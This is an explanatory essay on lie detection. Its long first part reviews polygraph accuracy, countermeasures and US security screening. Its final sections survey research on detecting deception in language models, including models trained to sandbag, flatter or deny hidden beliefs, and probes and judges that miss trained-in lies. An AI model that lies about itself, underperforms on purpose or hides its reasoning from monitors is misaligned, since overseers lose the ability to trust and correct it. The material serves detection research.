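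Honts, Raskin and Kircher are among the polygraph's main defenders, so they were probably not trying to make it look bad. But an independent laboratory might use different training, examiners or scoring and get a different success rate.

Countermeasures could work better or worse outside the laboratory. A suspect facing prison has more reason to practise than a student hoping for course credit, and a foreign intelligence service could train an agent for months. But fear may make it harder for an examinee to control his reactions or hide that he is using countermeasures. In the Secret Service comparison, lying suspects also scored further in the deceptive direction than guilty volunteers did, so a shift large enough for a volunteer to pass might leave a suspect below the cutoff. A field examiner can also question the suspect about anything suspicious, repeat the test or press him for a confession.

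The Council found no study of examinees who were both highly motivated and extensively trained to beat the test, which would be the most important experiment. It thought classified research might exist, but nobody mentioned any to the committee, even in a classified briefing that some members attended. Researchers could hardly run such a study on criminal suspects, because teaching a guilty person to deceive the police would be unethical and probably illegal.

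The evidence that people can beat the polygraph therefore has the same weakness as the laboratory evidence that it is accurate. Honts and colleagues argue in their meta-analysis that laboratory results on the CQT deserve serious weight in estimates of its accuracy in the field. If so, the finding that half of trained volunteers beat the test deserves serious weight too. Critics who dismiss mock-crime accuracy as irrelevant to real suspects can't treat a 50 percent success rate in a mock crime as an estimate for real spies.

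Still, it takes less evidence to show that the polygraph is open to manipulation than to show that it catches 85 percent of liars. The 85 percent figure has to hold for real suspects, while the manipulation claim requires only that some people can beat the test and that nothing in a real test would reliably stop them. The experiments show that some volunteers can beat it. No one has yet shown that examiners or their instruments can stop a well-prepared person, and a security agency has good reason to assume that they can't until someone tests this.

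### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 and continued spying until his arrest in 1994. The US Senate's intelligence committee described both tests in its 1994 report on the case. Ames had far more to lose than volunteers in laboratory studies do, and investigators established his guilt by other means, so the tests clearly failed to detect his deception.

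His case doesn't show that countermeasures caused the failure. A test that catches 80 percent of liars misses one in five even if they don't try to beat it. If the results of two tests were independent, one spy in 25 would pass both. The share is probably higher in practice, because whatever helped a spy pass the first time, such as weak reactions or a trusting examiner, may help him again.

No one can calculate a failure rate from a list of such cases either, because that requires knowing how many spies took the test, including those who failed it and those who were never caught. An applicant who fails may not get the job, and the agency may never find out whether he was a spy. If he was, his absence from the list makes the test look worse than it is. The list also omits spies who passed and were never exposed, which makes the test look better, and nobody knows how many people are in either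 group.

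## The 2003 National Academies verdict and the use of the polygraph in screening

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, also adopted polygraph screening out of fear of espionage. In 1998 intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets from the laboratories, and in March 1999 the Department began testing about 800 employees. According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), a Congressional Research Service briefing, Congress then told the Department to test 13,000 people, the Energy Secretary replied that 800 were enough, and Congress extended the programme again the next year. Some of the laboratories' scientists kept attacking the test as unscientific.

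The Department hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence, and in 2001 Congress ordered the Department to redesign the programme with the findings in mind. The Academy's National Research Council set up a committee under the statistician Stephen Fienberg to assess the research on polygraph tests, "in particular for personnel security screening". Almost all the research concerned specific incidents, so the committee had to judge screening largely from studies of mock thefts and police cases.

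### How the committee chose its evidence

The committee searched databases and bibliographies, and wrote to leading researchers on all sides of the dispute and to every federal agency that screened staff by polygraph. It collected reports of 194 studies, which its staff checked against six minimum criteria. A study had to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, establish the truth independently of the test, include both guilty and innocent people, give enough data to calculate accuracy, and use scorers who did not know who was guilty. Experiments also had to assign people to the guilty and innocent groups acceptably.

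The staff kept studies they were unsure about, and 102 reached the committee. Two members read each study and graded it from 1 (best) to 5 on internal validity and on salience, which included how closely the study resembled real testing. The pooled figures come from the 57 studies that had adequate methods and usable data. Only about ten of those (18 percent) averaged 2 or better for internal validity, and about five (9 percent) did for salience. The National Research Council concluded that few of the 57 were good enough to win funding from the main US public science agencies.

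The six criteria removed the weakest studies but not the problems that the remaining ones shared. For instance, the National Research Council accepted a confession as sufficient independent proof of the truth, so the criteria did not exclude studies with confession bias.

The National Research Council also worried about who had paid for the research. Most of the money came from agencies that rely on the polygraph, and the Defense Department's polygraph school both sponsored studies and trained examiners. The committee heard that agencies had stopped researchers from presenting results at conferences, recalled a report with awkward findings and removed people from their posts. Most of these stories dated from the early 1990s, and the committee did not investigate them. But two agencies failed to give the committee itself unclassified studies that it had asked for, and one of them said it had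 to protect its sources and methods.

The committee found little difference in reported accuracy between agency-funded and independent studies. If agencies had buried unfavourable results, their remaining studies should have reported higher accuracy, so suppression probably did not distort the averages much. The comparison was crude, however, because it was often unclear how independent a study's funding had been. An agency that used the polygraph sponsored the committee, but this does not seem to have softened the committee's conclusions.

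### Well above chance, well below perfection

The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It limited this finding to people who resemble those studied in the research and are untrained in countermeasures. It gave no percentage because the evidence did not allow a precise estimate. It also could not determine whether accuracy stays the same across personality types, medical conditions, or ways of choosing the questions.

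The committee found essentially no evidence on whether the test adds anything to what investigators can learn by other means. Honts and colleagues later tried to fill this gap by comparing polygraph results with the unaided judgements of lay people, who are correct about 54 percent of the time. The polygraph was much more informative. But a detective with a case file usually knows more than a stranger who judges a suspect by his manner, so the comparison probably exaggerates what the test adds.

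The committee also concluded, partly by analogy with medical tests, that the research overstates the accuracy of real polygraph tests. Medical tests usually do worse in everyday use than in their first trials, and the National Research Council cites a series of medical studies to support this. In everyday use, doctors order a test for people with early or mild disease, some of whom have other illnesses or take medicines that interfere with it.

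Much of this has a counterpart in polygraph testing. In a mild case, a man might have lent a burglar his van and chosen not to ask why. He is harder to classify than a volunteer in a mock-crime experiment, who either took $10 from a purse or did not, and these experiments leave out people like him.

The analogy with medical tests is less helpful on the question of stakes, because a suspect's reactions may well change with the threat of prison, while a tumour is unaffected by what the patient has to lose from the diagnosis. Examiners say that this threat makes the polygraph more accurate, and we can't use the history of medical tests to refute them. The committee replied that it had found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence for their claim. That is a fair reply, but higher stakes could still make up for some of the accuracy lost in other ways.

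In its chapter on the evidence, the National Research Council writes that the research figures "most likely" overstate accuracy in real investigations, but in its executive summary it writes that they are "almost certainly" too high. The medical analogy better supports the more cautious "most likely". The committee also admitted that it could not estimate the size of the overstatement.

### Vague questions and unspecified offences

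A screening examiner has no known offence to ask about and has to use questions such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" A burglary suspect knows whether he broke into the house, but an employee who once mentioned a project to his wife may not know whether the honest answer to the screening question is yes. Two people who have done the same thing may understand the question differently and react differently to it. The National Research Council found no agency with clear and stable rules for judging whether an answer to such a question was truthful.

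Vague questions also weaken the comparison the CQT depends on. When the relevant questions are about unspecified past misconduct, they closely resemble the comparison questions, so both liars and truthful people have less reason to react differently to the two kinds.

Testing job applicants also requires a prediction, because the agency wants to know whether someone will become a spy but can only ask about what he has already done. The National Research Council found no plausible theory, let alone evidence, linking a lie about past drug use to later disclosures of classified information.

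A few researchers have staged mock screenings, in which the examiner knows neither who is lying nor which question the liar will answer falsely. Barland, Honts and Barger published three such experiments in 1989. In the first, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty people. In the second, they caught more of the guilty but had little success identifying which offence each had committed.

The Defense Department's polygraph school got better results with the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which the Energy Department used to screen its employees. According to the National Research Council, one study found an accuracy index of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85 percent and a false positive rate of about 22 percent. But the researchers had told the guilty volunteers to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them, so if an accused person did not confess, the examiner knew immediately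 that the accusation was probably wrong. The examiner could then look for another explanation for the person's reactions, and the researchers dropped some people from the study because of such explanations.

Such exclusions could lower the false positive rate. In an invented example, 30 of 100 truthful volunteers fail, and ten of those 30 are dropped. The remaining 90 include 20 who failed, so the rate falls from 30 percent to 22 percent. The researchers made no similar effort to explain away the reactions of guilty volunteers who failed.

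Two small pilot studies of applicant screening, by Raskin and Kircher in 1990 and by Honts and Amato in 1999, were in the bottom quarter, by accuracy index, of the studies the committee pooled. In several mock screenings, examiners could tell that someone had lied but not which answer was false. In a real screening, an examiner could question a spy who failed the test about the wrong topic, be satisfied when he admits to a minor lapse, and miss the espionage.

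The committee found only one study that reported accuracy in real screening. In 1998 Brownlie, Johnson and Knill reported on 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. The examiners used an older format that compares relevant questions with neutral ones, and judged the charts by overall impression. They asked about traffic and felony convictions, bankruptcies, and marijuana use in the past 30 days. The accuracy index was 0.81, well above chance but again in the bottom quarter.

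The study did not meet the committee's minimum criteria, and results based on impressions may not hold for other examiners. The questions were also unusually concrete for a screening test, since an applicant knows whether he has gone bankrupt. A test with vaguer questions about disloyalty might do worse.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee's best-known argument does not depend on these studies. The committee supposes that an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, with a polygraph that has an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought possible in real screening. It then calculates the results for two cutoffs, one strict enough to catch 80 percent of the spies and one lenient enough to pass almost every loyal employee.

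| Cutoff | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Friendly | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the suspicious cutoff, 1,606 people fail, and only one in 200 is a spy. The polygraph can't show which of them are spies, so the agency must investigate all 1,606 or put their careers on hold. With the friendly cutoff, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies keep their access to secrets.

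The friendly test still classifies 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and declared everyone loyal would be right about 99.9 percent of them. Passing the friendly test is also weak evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245.

The National Research Council summarises the problem with what it calls the false positive index, the number of truthful people who fail for every liar caught. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then:

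false positive index = (*f* / *s*) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

The first factor depends on the test and its cutoff, and is 0.2 (0.16 divided by 0.8) for the suspicious cutoff. The second depends only on the share of examinees who are lying. It is 1 if half of them are lying and 999 if one in 1,000 is. The same test therefore produces one false alarm for every five liars caught among the criminal suspects, but about 200 false alarms for every spy caught among the employees.

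Better polygraph tests could not realistically overcome this problem. To catch 80 percent of the spies with only one false alarm for each spy caught, a test could wrongly flag no more than eight of the 9,990 loyal employees. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the test would need an accuracy index of about 0.998. With the Atlanta study's index of 0.81, a test that caught the same share of spies would wrongly flag about 3,400 loyal employees.

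Nobody knows the true base rate, and it depends on the offence. Far more employees have probably discussed classified information improperly than have spied for another country. The Council thought major threats much rarer than one employee in 100, and noted that one major spy had been caught among the perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Readers can try other assumptions using the tables and graphs in *Appendix I* of the National Academies' review. At a base rate of one in 1,000 or below, there are hundreds of false alarms for each spy caught, even under optimistic assumptions.

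Some kinds of screening are more promising. In late 2001 US forces held hundreds of detainees captured in Afghanistan, and a sizable proportion may have belonged to Al Qaeda. Interrogators could have asked about the layout of training camps, which members would know and most other people would not. In such cases examiners can use the CIT, and liars are much more common than spies are among a laboratory's staff. The committee advised agencies to judge each use separately, by the likely base rate and the harm each kind of error would do.

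### What agencies do with a pass

Several agencies, including the Energy Department, seem to have chosen friendly cutoffs, although the committee called its evidence for this anecdotal. In one year's counterintelligence tests at the Defense Department, 290 of 8,784 people, or 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. If 3 percent of loyal employees fail, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 catches about half of the spies, and one with an index of 0.81 catches about a quarter.

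After discovering that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, the FBI gave polygraph tests to about 700 staff. Its director said in 2002 that fewer than 1 percent of the results remained unresolved. The National Research Council doubted that such a programme would have caught Hanssen. A test that catches a fifth of spies, like the friendly one in the table, would miss the same spy three times in a row about half the time, if the results were independent.

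The committee worried more about how officials interpreted these passes. After talking with officials in several agencies, including the FBI, it concluded that many of them considered anyone who passed to be cleared. But when almost everyone passes, a pass is very weak evidence of loyalty, and an agency that relaxes its other precautions because of it may be less safe than one that doesn't use the polygraph.

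Two government commissions had recently made recommendations about screening. One, led by the former FBI director William Webster, wanted the Bureau to screen more of its staff but not to punish anyone because of a polygraph result alone. It wanted to avoid a repeat of events at the CIA, where several hundred unresolved tests had left officers waiting for a resolution, some for years. The other, led by John Hamre, recommended less screening at the Energy Department and other changes that would make spying harder. The Council objected that neither had dealt explicitly with the danger of trusting people because they had passed the test.

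Another reason for agencies to keep the polygraph is that people who believe in it may confess or decide not to apply. According to a 1983 study for Congress, cited by the Congressional Research Service, National Security Agency officials cared more about such admissions than about the test results. The committee accepted that screening probably has some value of this kind but called the evidence anecdotal. It also found no evidence that people confess more readily with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. This benefit therefore doesn't show that the polygraph can detect lies, and it may shrink as employees learn how often the test is wrong.

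Doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, such as a biopsy, but polygraph examiners have no such second test. The committee therefore advised agencies that insist on screening to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for dismissal.

### How the FBI treats an inconclusive result

Research on accuracy is of limited use to an agency that applies different rules from those studied. Honts and colleagues report that an FBI supervisor, who also taught at the government's polygraph school, testified about the Bureau's policy in *U.S. v. Tennison*, a 2016 criminal case. He said the FBI tried hard to avoid missing guilty people and had almost no concern about failing innocent ones. It had chosen its question format, scoring system and decision rule accordingly, and it treated inconclusive results as signs of deception.

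Honts applied this policy to government data on polygraph tests in 2017. He calculated that 83 percent of innocent examinees would be interrogated, which could lead some of them to confess falsely.

If Honts is right, failing an FBI test is very weak evidence of guilt. Suppose that half of 100 suspects are guilty and that the test catches all of them. About 42 of the 50 innocent suspects would also fail, so failing would raise the probability of guilt only from 50 to about 55 percent.

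The calculation relies on one official's testimony and on data chosen by Honts, who is an expert witness. But the Secret Service study described earlier is consistent with its result. If that study's blind scorers had counted inconclusive results as deceptive, 48 percent of truthful answers would have failed instead of 9 percent.

The Bureau appears to have been much more lenient with its own staff in 2002, when fewer than 1 percent remained under suspicion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lower one counts only cases still unresolved after the first test. Still, they suggest that an agency can use the polygraph very differently on suspects and on colleagues.

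### The Energy Department's response

In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed to keep his Department's screening programme largely unchanged. He argued that it already followed the committee's advice, because the Department used a failed test only to start a fuller investigation. Senator Jeff Bingaman replied that relying on such an inaccurate technique could create false confidence, and Senator Pete Domenici called the programme an affront. By September the Deputy Secretary was recommending that the Department screen about 4,500 people instead of potentially more than 20,000.

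According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department's final rule, issued in October 2006, limited polygraph tests of employees and applicants to five grounds, including evidence of secret dealings with a foreign power and a request from another agency to which the employee was going. The Department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007. Its guidelines prohibited basing access decisions solely on a polygraph result.

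Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms, but it changes the odds that someone who fails is a spy only if the agency picks people who are more likely to be spies. If one in 20 employees with suspicious foreign contacts were a spy, the suspicious cutoff in the committee's example would produce about four false alarms for each spy caught, compared with 200 among all employees. However, one of the five grounds for testing was random selection, and a randomly chosen employee is no more likely to be a spy than anyone else. The Department justified random tests as a deterrent, which the committee had considered a possible benefit.

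The rule was still in force in February 2009. The Defense Department, by contrast, increased its counterintelligence screening in 2008 and began to hire outside contractors to give the tests. According to press reports, it also planned to issue hand-held lie detectors to troops in Afghanistan and later in Iraq. Fienberg called this "a mockery of what we advocated". Members of the review team likewise complained in *Issues in Science and Technology* that new uses of the polygraph were spreading into areas with even less scientific support than criminal cases.

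### The quarrel over what the Council said

Critics and defenders of the polygraph still disagree about what the committee found. In 2019 Iacono and Ben-Shakhar wrote that it had found the polygraph's scientific basis weak and its error rate unknown, and that 15 more years of research had not changed this. They also complained that many authors had misrepresented the review as evidence of high accuracy. Honts and colleagues called this article "particularly egregious" and argued that most of its claims were unsupported speculation.

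The National Research Council found that the polygraph performs well above chance, but it also called the theory behind the test "quite weak" and declined to give a precise estimate of accuracy. The critics' summary is accurate but omits the finding that the test beats chance.

The critics' complaint about misquotation is also fair. Honts and colleagues include the 2003 review in a list of reviews that "generally produced overall accuracy estimates of over 85%". The National Research Council published no such percentage. It reported medians of 0.86 for laboratory studies and 0.89 for field studies, but these are values of the accuracy index, and the Council reminded readers that they don't translate into percentages of correct results.

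The review also led the American Polygraph Association to reform its standards. From 2012, its members had to use techniques that published studies had tested. Techniques meant for evidence had to reach 90 percent accuracy, and those for investigations 80 percent, with no more than 20 percent of results inconclusive. Gougler and colleagues surveyed the research in 2011 to identify which techniques qualified. Across 38 studies, they found that about 87 percent of decisions were correct, and described the polygraph as "highly accurate" but not nearly perfect.

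That 87 percent excludes the 13 percent of tests that were inconclusive. Counting those, about 76 of every 100 tests gave the right result and 11 gave the wrong one. The 76 percent is close to the 78 percent implied by the Council's laboratory figure, so the two reviews differ less about the research than the phrase "highly accurate" suggests.

Gougler and colleagues also warned that confessions, unpublished failures and developers who test their own techniques could all inflate the average. They left out two techniques with reported accuracy above 99 percent, both of which had been studied with help from their own developers. In a study of one technique, the researchers had removed one of only six truthful participants, who had falsely confessed. For the other, the researchers at first supplied scores only from cases that the scorers had got right.

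The remaining disagreement is about how far such figures apply to real suspects. The committee thought them too high, while Honts and colleagues argue in their meta-analysis that experiments without incentives understate the test's accuracy. The answer matters a great deal to an innocent burglary suspect but makes little difference to the case against mass screening. Honts and colleagues calculated an average sensitivity of 88 percent and a false positive rate of 16 percent, although they distrust averages from studies with different cutoffs. Even with those figures, testing the 10,000 employees would catch about nine of the ten spies and fail about 1,570 loyal people.

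The American Polygraph Association set a lower standard for screening than for investigations. Near the end of the 2011 survey, its board endorsed screening techniques that research had shown to be significantly more accurate than chance.

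## Testing AI deception detectors on models made to deceive

To test an AI deception detector, researchers instruct or train a language model to lie and check whether the detector can tell the model's lies from its honest answers. They can make as many of these constructed deceivers as they need. The models resemble volunteers in a mock-crime experiment, who also lie because an experimenter has arranged it.

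The detectors use different evidence from a polygraph. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in dozens of successive layers. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A detector may use the activations, the reasoning, the answer or the model's replies to follow-up questions.

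Most researchers say a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. To find out what it believes, they usually ask the same question without any pressure or instruction to lie. If a model then places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but places it in London when instructed to deceive, the London answer counts as a lie. If it gives London as the answer both times, it has made a mistake, and the researchers drop the question.

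### Building and scoring a detector

To build a detector, researchers first collect honest and deceptive answers. They often ask a model the same questions under two system prompts, or standing instructions given before the conversation. One prompt tells the model to answer honestly, and the other tells it to lie.

They then need a way to turn each answer into a score. The simplest is a judge, a language model that reads the conversation and rates how likely it is that the speaker lied. A probe is a small classifier that works on the activations instead. If *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer, the usual probe computes:

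probability of deception = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the honest examples from the deceptive ones, and the function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

A probe might learn only which sentences are true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way to prevent this. The researchers feed the model the same factual sentence twice, once after an honest system prompt and once after a dishonest one. They cut off the last five tokens, so the probe may get "The blue whale is the..." but not the word "largest" or "smallest". That leaves the probe to learn the difference the system prompt made. But *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) warns that a probe can learn any change of style the prompt causes, as well as deception.

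Next, the researchers choose a threshold. Many run the detector on ordinary, harmless conversations and set the threshold so that the detector flags 1 percent of them. This requires no examples of lies, but the false positive rate may differ in other kinds of conversation.

Finally, they test the detector on new data. Many report the accuracy index, usually called AUROC in this field. Others report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures, but balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. A detector that ranks every lie above every honest answer has an index of 1, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5 if the threshold is so high that it flags nothing.

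The result also depends on where the lies came from. Prompted lies are the easiest to produce, because the researcher only has to ask for them. Trained-in lies come from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behaviour the researcher wants. A model trained this way is called a model organism. Other lies arise without anyone prompting or training the model to lie, for instance because lying helps it reach a goal. Researchers have few clear examples of these, so they put ordinary models in situations that give them a reason to lie and see whether they do.

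### Two promising early detectors

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a detector that needs no access to the model's activations. After a statement that might be a lie, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to that statement. Some were about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some were factual, and some had no right answer, including one in an invented language. The researchers reset the conversation after each question so that one reply could not affect the next. A classifier then used the 48 replies to estimate the probability that the model had lied.

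They trained the classifier on about 1,800 answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, half of them lies that it told on instruction. Without retraining it, they tried it on other models and other kinds of lie:

| Test | Accuracy index |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted lies on new topics | above 0.99 on average |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Four versions of LLaMA-30B trained to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
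| Five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 in roles with a motive to lie but no instruction | 0.76 |
| Wrong answers that agree with the user's suggestion | 0.42 |

The model's roles included selling a breed of dog prone to illness and talking to police about burglars who could take revenge. The last result in the table is worse than guessing, but it rose to 0.74 when the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of its replies.

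Pacchiardi and colleagues did not fully understand why the detector worked in so many settings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie again in its next answers. The detector may therefore respond to a general readiness to lie, which an instruction to lie would produce. If so, it could flag a model that has been told to lie but has not yet done so, and miss one that lies once and is honest afterwards. It still reached 0.98 on models that lied about only one topic, so the problem may not be severe. The researchers also found that no single threshold suited every experiment, and that choosing a new one required labelled lies.

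In early 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on pairs of honest and dishonest prompts and tested them on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as it concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on an evaluation (sandbagging) or played a role that gave it a reason to deceive. The accuracy index ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. But GPT-4o did about as well just by reading the transcripts, so much of the deception must have been visible in the text. The probes also seemed to react partly to text about deception, even when the model wasn't deceiving anyone.

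Apollo's best-known result was that its probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a 1 percent false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens. Correcting the mistake lowered sensitivity on the role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 percent. The mistake could not have affected the accuracy index.

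### Whether a model organism is lying

Cooney and colleagues also doubted that many of the models in earlier tests were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is some other colour. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to answer "green" as a reflex, as a person might say "fine" when asked how he is. A detector may therefore be right not to flag such a model, and if it does flag the model, it may have detected something other than a lie.

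A survey of seven families of openly available model organisms found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. The builders of three families had tested only whether the model behaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Other builders trained a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, but the model may have learned which hints to give without representing the word as a secret.

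The best evidence came from models trained to treat the user as male or as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. A model that has learned this should also apply it when nobody asks about gender, for example when translating a sentence into French. But one earlier model, trained to treat the user as female, still treated the user as male in 23 percent of such tests.

Many of these organisms were also built on Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably even without special training. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training, it made four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective. On another set of questions, it confessed 17.5 to 20 percent of the time to four behaviours that it had not been trained to have. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so at most 2.5 percent of the time. If a model's descriptions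 of itself are this unreliable, a false denial may be a mistake rather than a lie.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms, using seven designs and two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One design believes the user is male, another believes the user is female, and a third deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. Each of the other four either avoids helping with things that harm animals, invents academic citations about AI safety, presents itself as better than rival models, or flatters anyone who seems to work at the AI company Anthropic. They trained each design into both models, except one that did not lie consistently enough on Qwen 3.5.

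For each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and telling the model to deny it. They collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the model on the results without the system prompt. The finished organism reasons openly about the hidden behaviour but denies it in its answer. One, for example, wrote in its chain of thought that it knew the user was female, but answered that it had no information about her gender.

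The researchers discarded any answer in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had trained the models on written reasoning too, so the models might have learned to produce that reasoning automatically. They therefore tested three of the designs on unfamiliar tasks. The models with a belief about gender applied it 60 percent of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new maths questions, including one presented as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. This is good evidence that the training taught the models more than a fixed reply, though Cooney and colleagues call their checks probabilistic and accept that some labels may be wrong.

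### Four detectors on 31 models and 13 organisms

The study compared four detectors:

- **The reasoning judge.** GPT-5.5 Pro read the model's chain of thought and answer, but not the system prompt, and rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counted as a lie.
- **The Apollo probe.** This followed Apollo Research's method, with the threshold set correctly.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe.** The researchers asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and applied a probe to the activations at its yes or no. They trained the probe on honest answers, lies that the model then confessed and lies that it defended.
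- **The unrelated-questions classifier.** This was Pacchiardi and colleagues' method, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

They trained the last three afresh for every model, including every organism, and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations.

For prompted lies, the researchers asked the model trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie. They kept only questions the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, which left about 5,000 examples.

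The test covered 31 openly available models with between 2 billion and about 1 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability. The Apollo probe scored 0.64 on the small Qwen3-4B and 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the test. But the trend was inconsistent, especially for the Did-You-Lie probe, which scored only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model.

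The judge scored 0.98 on both GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 on Gemma 3 27B, neither of which writes out its reasoning before answering. The judge may therefore do better on more capable models partly because it has a chain of thought to read.

On the model organisms, the other three detectors did much worse. The table gives the medians that Cooney and colleagues report:

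| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | Accuracy index, prompted lies | Accuracy index, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The balanced accuracies for prompted lies differ from the study's separate results for the two base models, which were 0.84 and 0.95 for the Apollo probe, 0.88 and 0.93 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and 0.76 and 0.80 for unrelated questions. The fall is large whichever set of figures is used.

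The two probes have the same accuracy index on trained-in lies, so they ranked lies above honest answers equally well. The Apollo probe's lower balanced accuracy suggests that its threshold was poorly set for the organisms. If the scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for an index of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. But finding that threshold would require examples of the organisms' lies, which an operator looking for an unknown deceiver would not have.

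Two of these detectors also failed without fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender organisms. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they were already poor at detecting this kind of secret. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same prompted lies, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the organisms.

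The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on lies that models had been trained to tell, by far the best result. But the researchers had kept only answers in which the chain of thought revealed the model's belief, so they had selected lies that such a judge could catch. They also had not told any model to hide its intentions in its reasoning. The judge can therefore often catch a model whose reasoning reveals what it believes, but the researchers did not test it on models whose reasoning doesn't.

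Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support claims such as a 95 percent probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. They think detectors could more plausibly help auditors as one tool among many, where even a moderate signal is useful. They did not train any model to evade the detectors, and both base models come from the same family, so they don't claim that the results hold for lies that arise in other ways.

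### From one kind of lie to another

In 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published *Liars' Bench*, a collection that includes both prompted and trained-in lies, to test whether a detector trained on one kind of lie can detect other kinds. The detectors they tried, including Apollo-style probes, had balanced accuracies near chance in many settings, particularly when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie.

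In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) looked more closely at four parts of the collection. In one, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it has learned the user's gender through fine-tuning and denies knowing it. In the other two, it faces a harmful request, such as for help with a biological weapon, and either picks an answer it knows is wrong or denies having the knowledge.

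They trained probes on separate examples and tested them on Mistral Small 3.1 24B. One probe used the activations of the answer itself, while another used those that followed the question "Was your last response deceptive?" For comparison, they trained a third probe on half of the lies of each kind, again using the follow-up question, and tested it on the other half. These are the accuracy indexes for probes about two thirds of the way through the model's layers:

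| Kind of lie | Answer probe, trained on other data | Follow-up probe, trained on other data | Follow-up probe, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to harmful requests | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying harmful knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The two follow-up columns use the same type of activations and differ mainly in their training data. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate these lies from honest answers, but a probe trained on other lies fails to detect it. With an index of 0.13, the probe usually scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. Reversing its scores would give 0.87, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled examples.

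The results for wrong answers to harmful requests are less reliable than the rest because many of the labels appear to be wrong, which would lower even a good detector's score. When Cooney and colleagues used another AI model to check the labels for Llama 3.3 70B in this part of *Liars' Bench*, its judgments differed from the labels for 34 percent of the answers labeled as lies and 13 percent of those labeled as honest.

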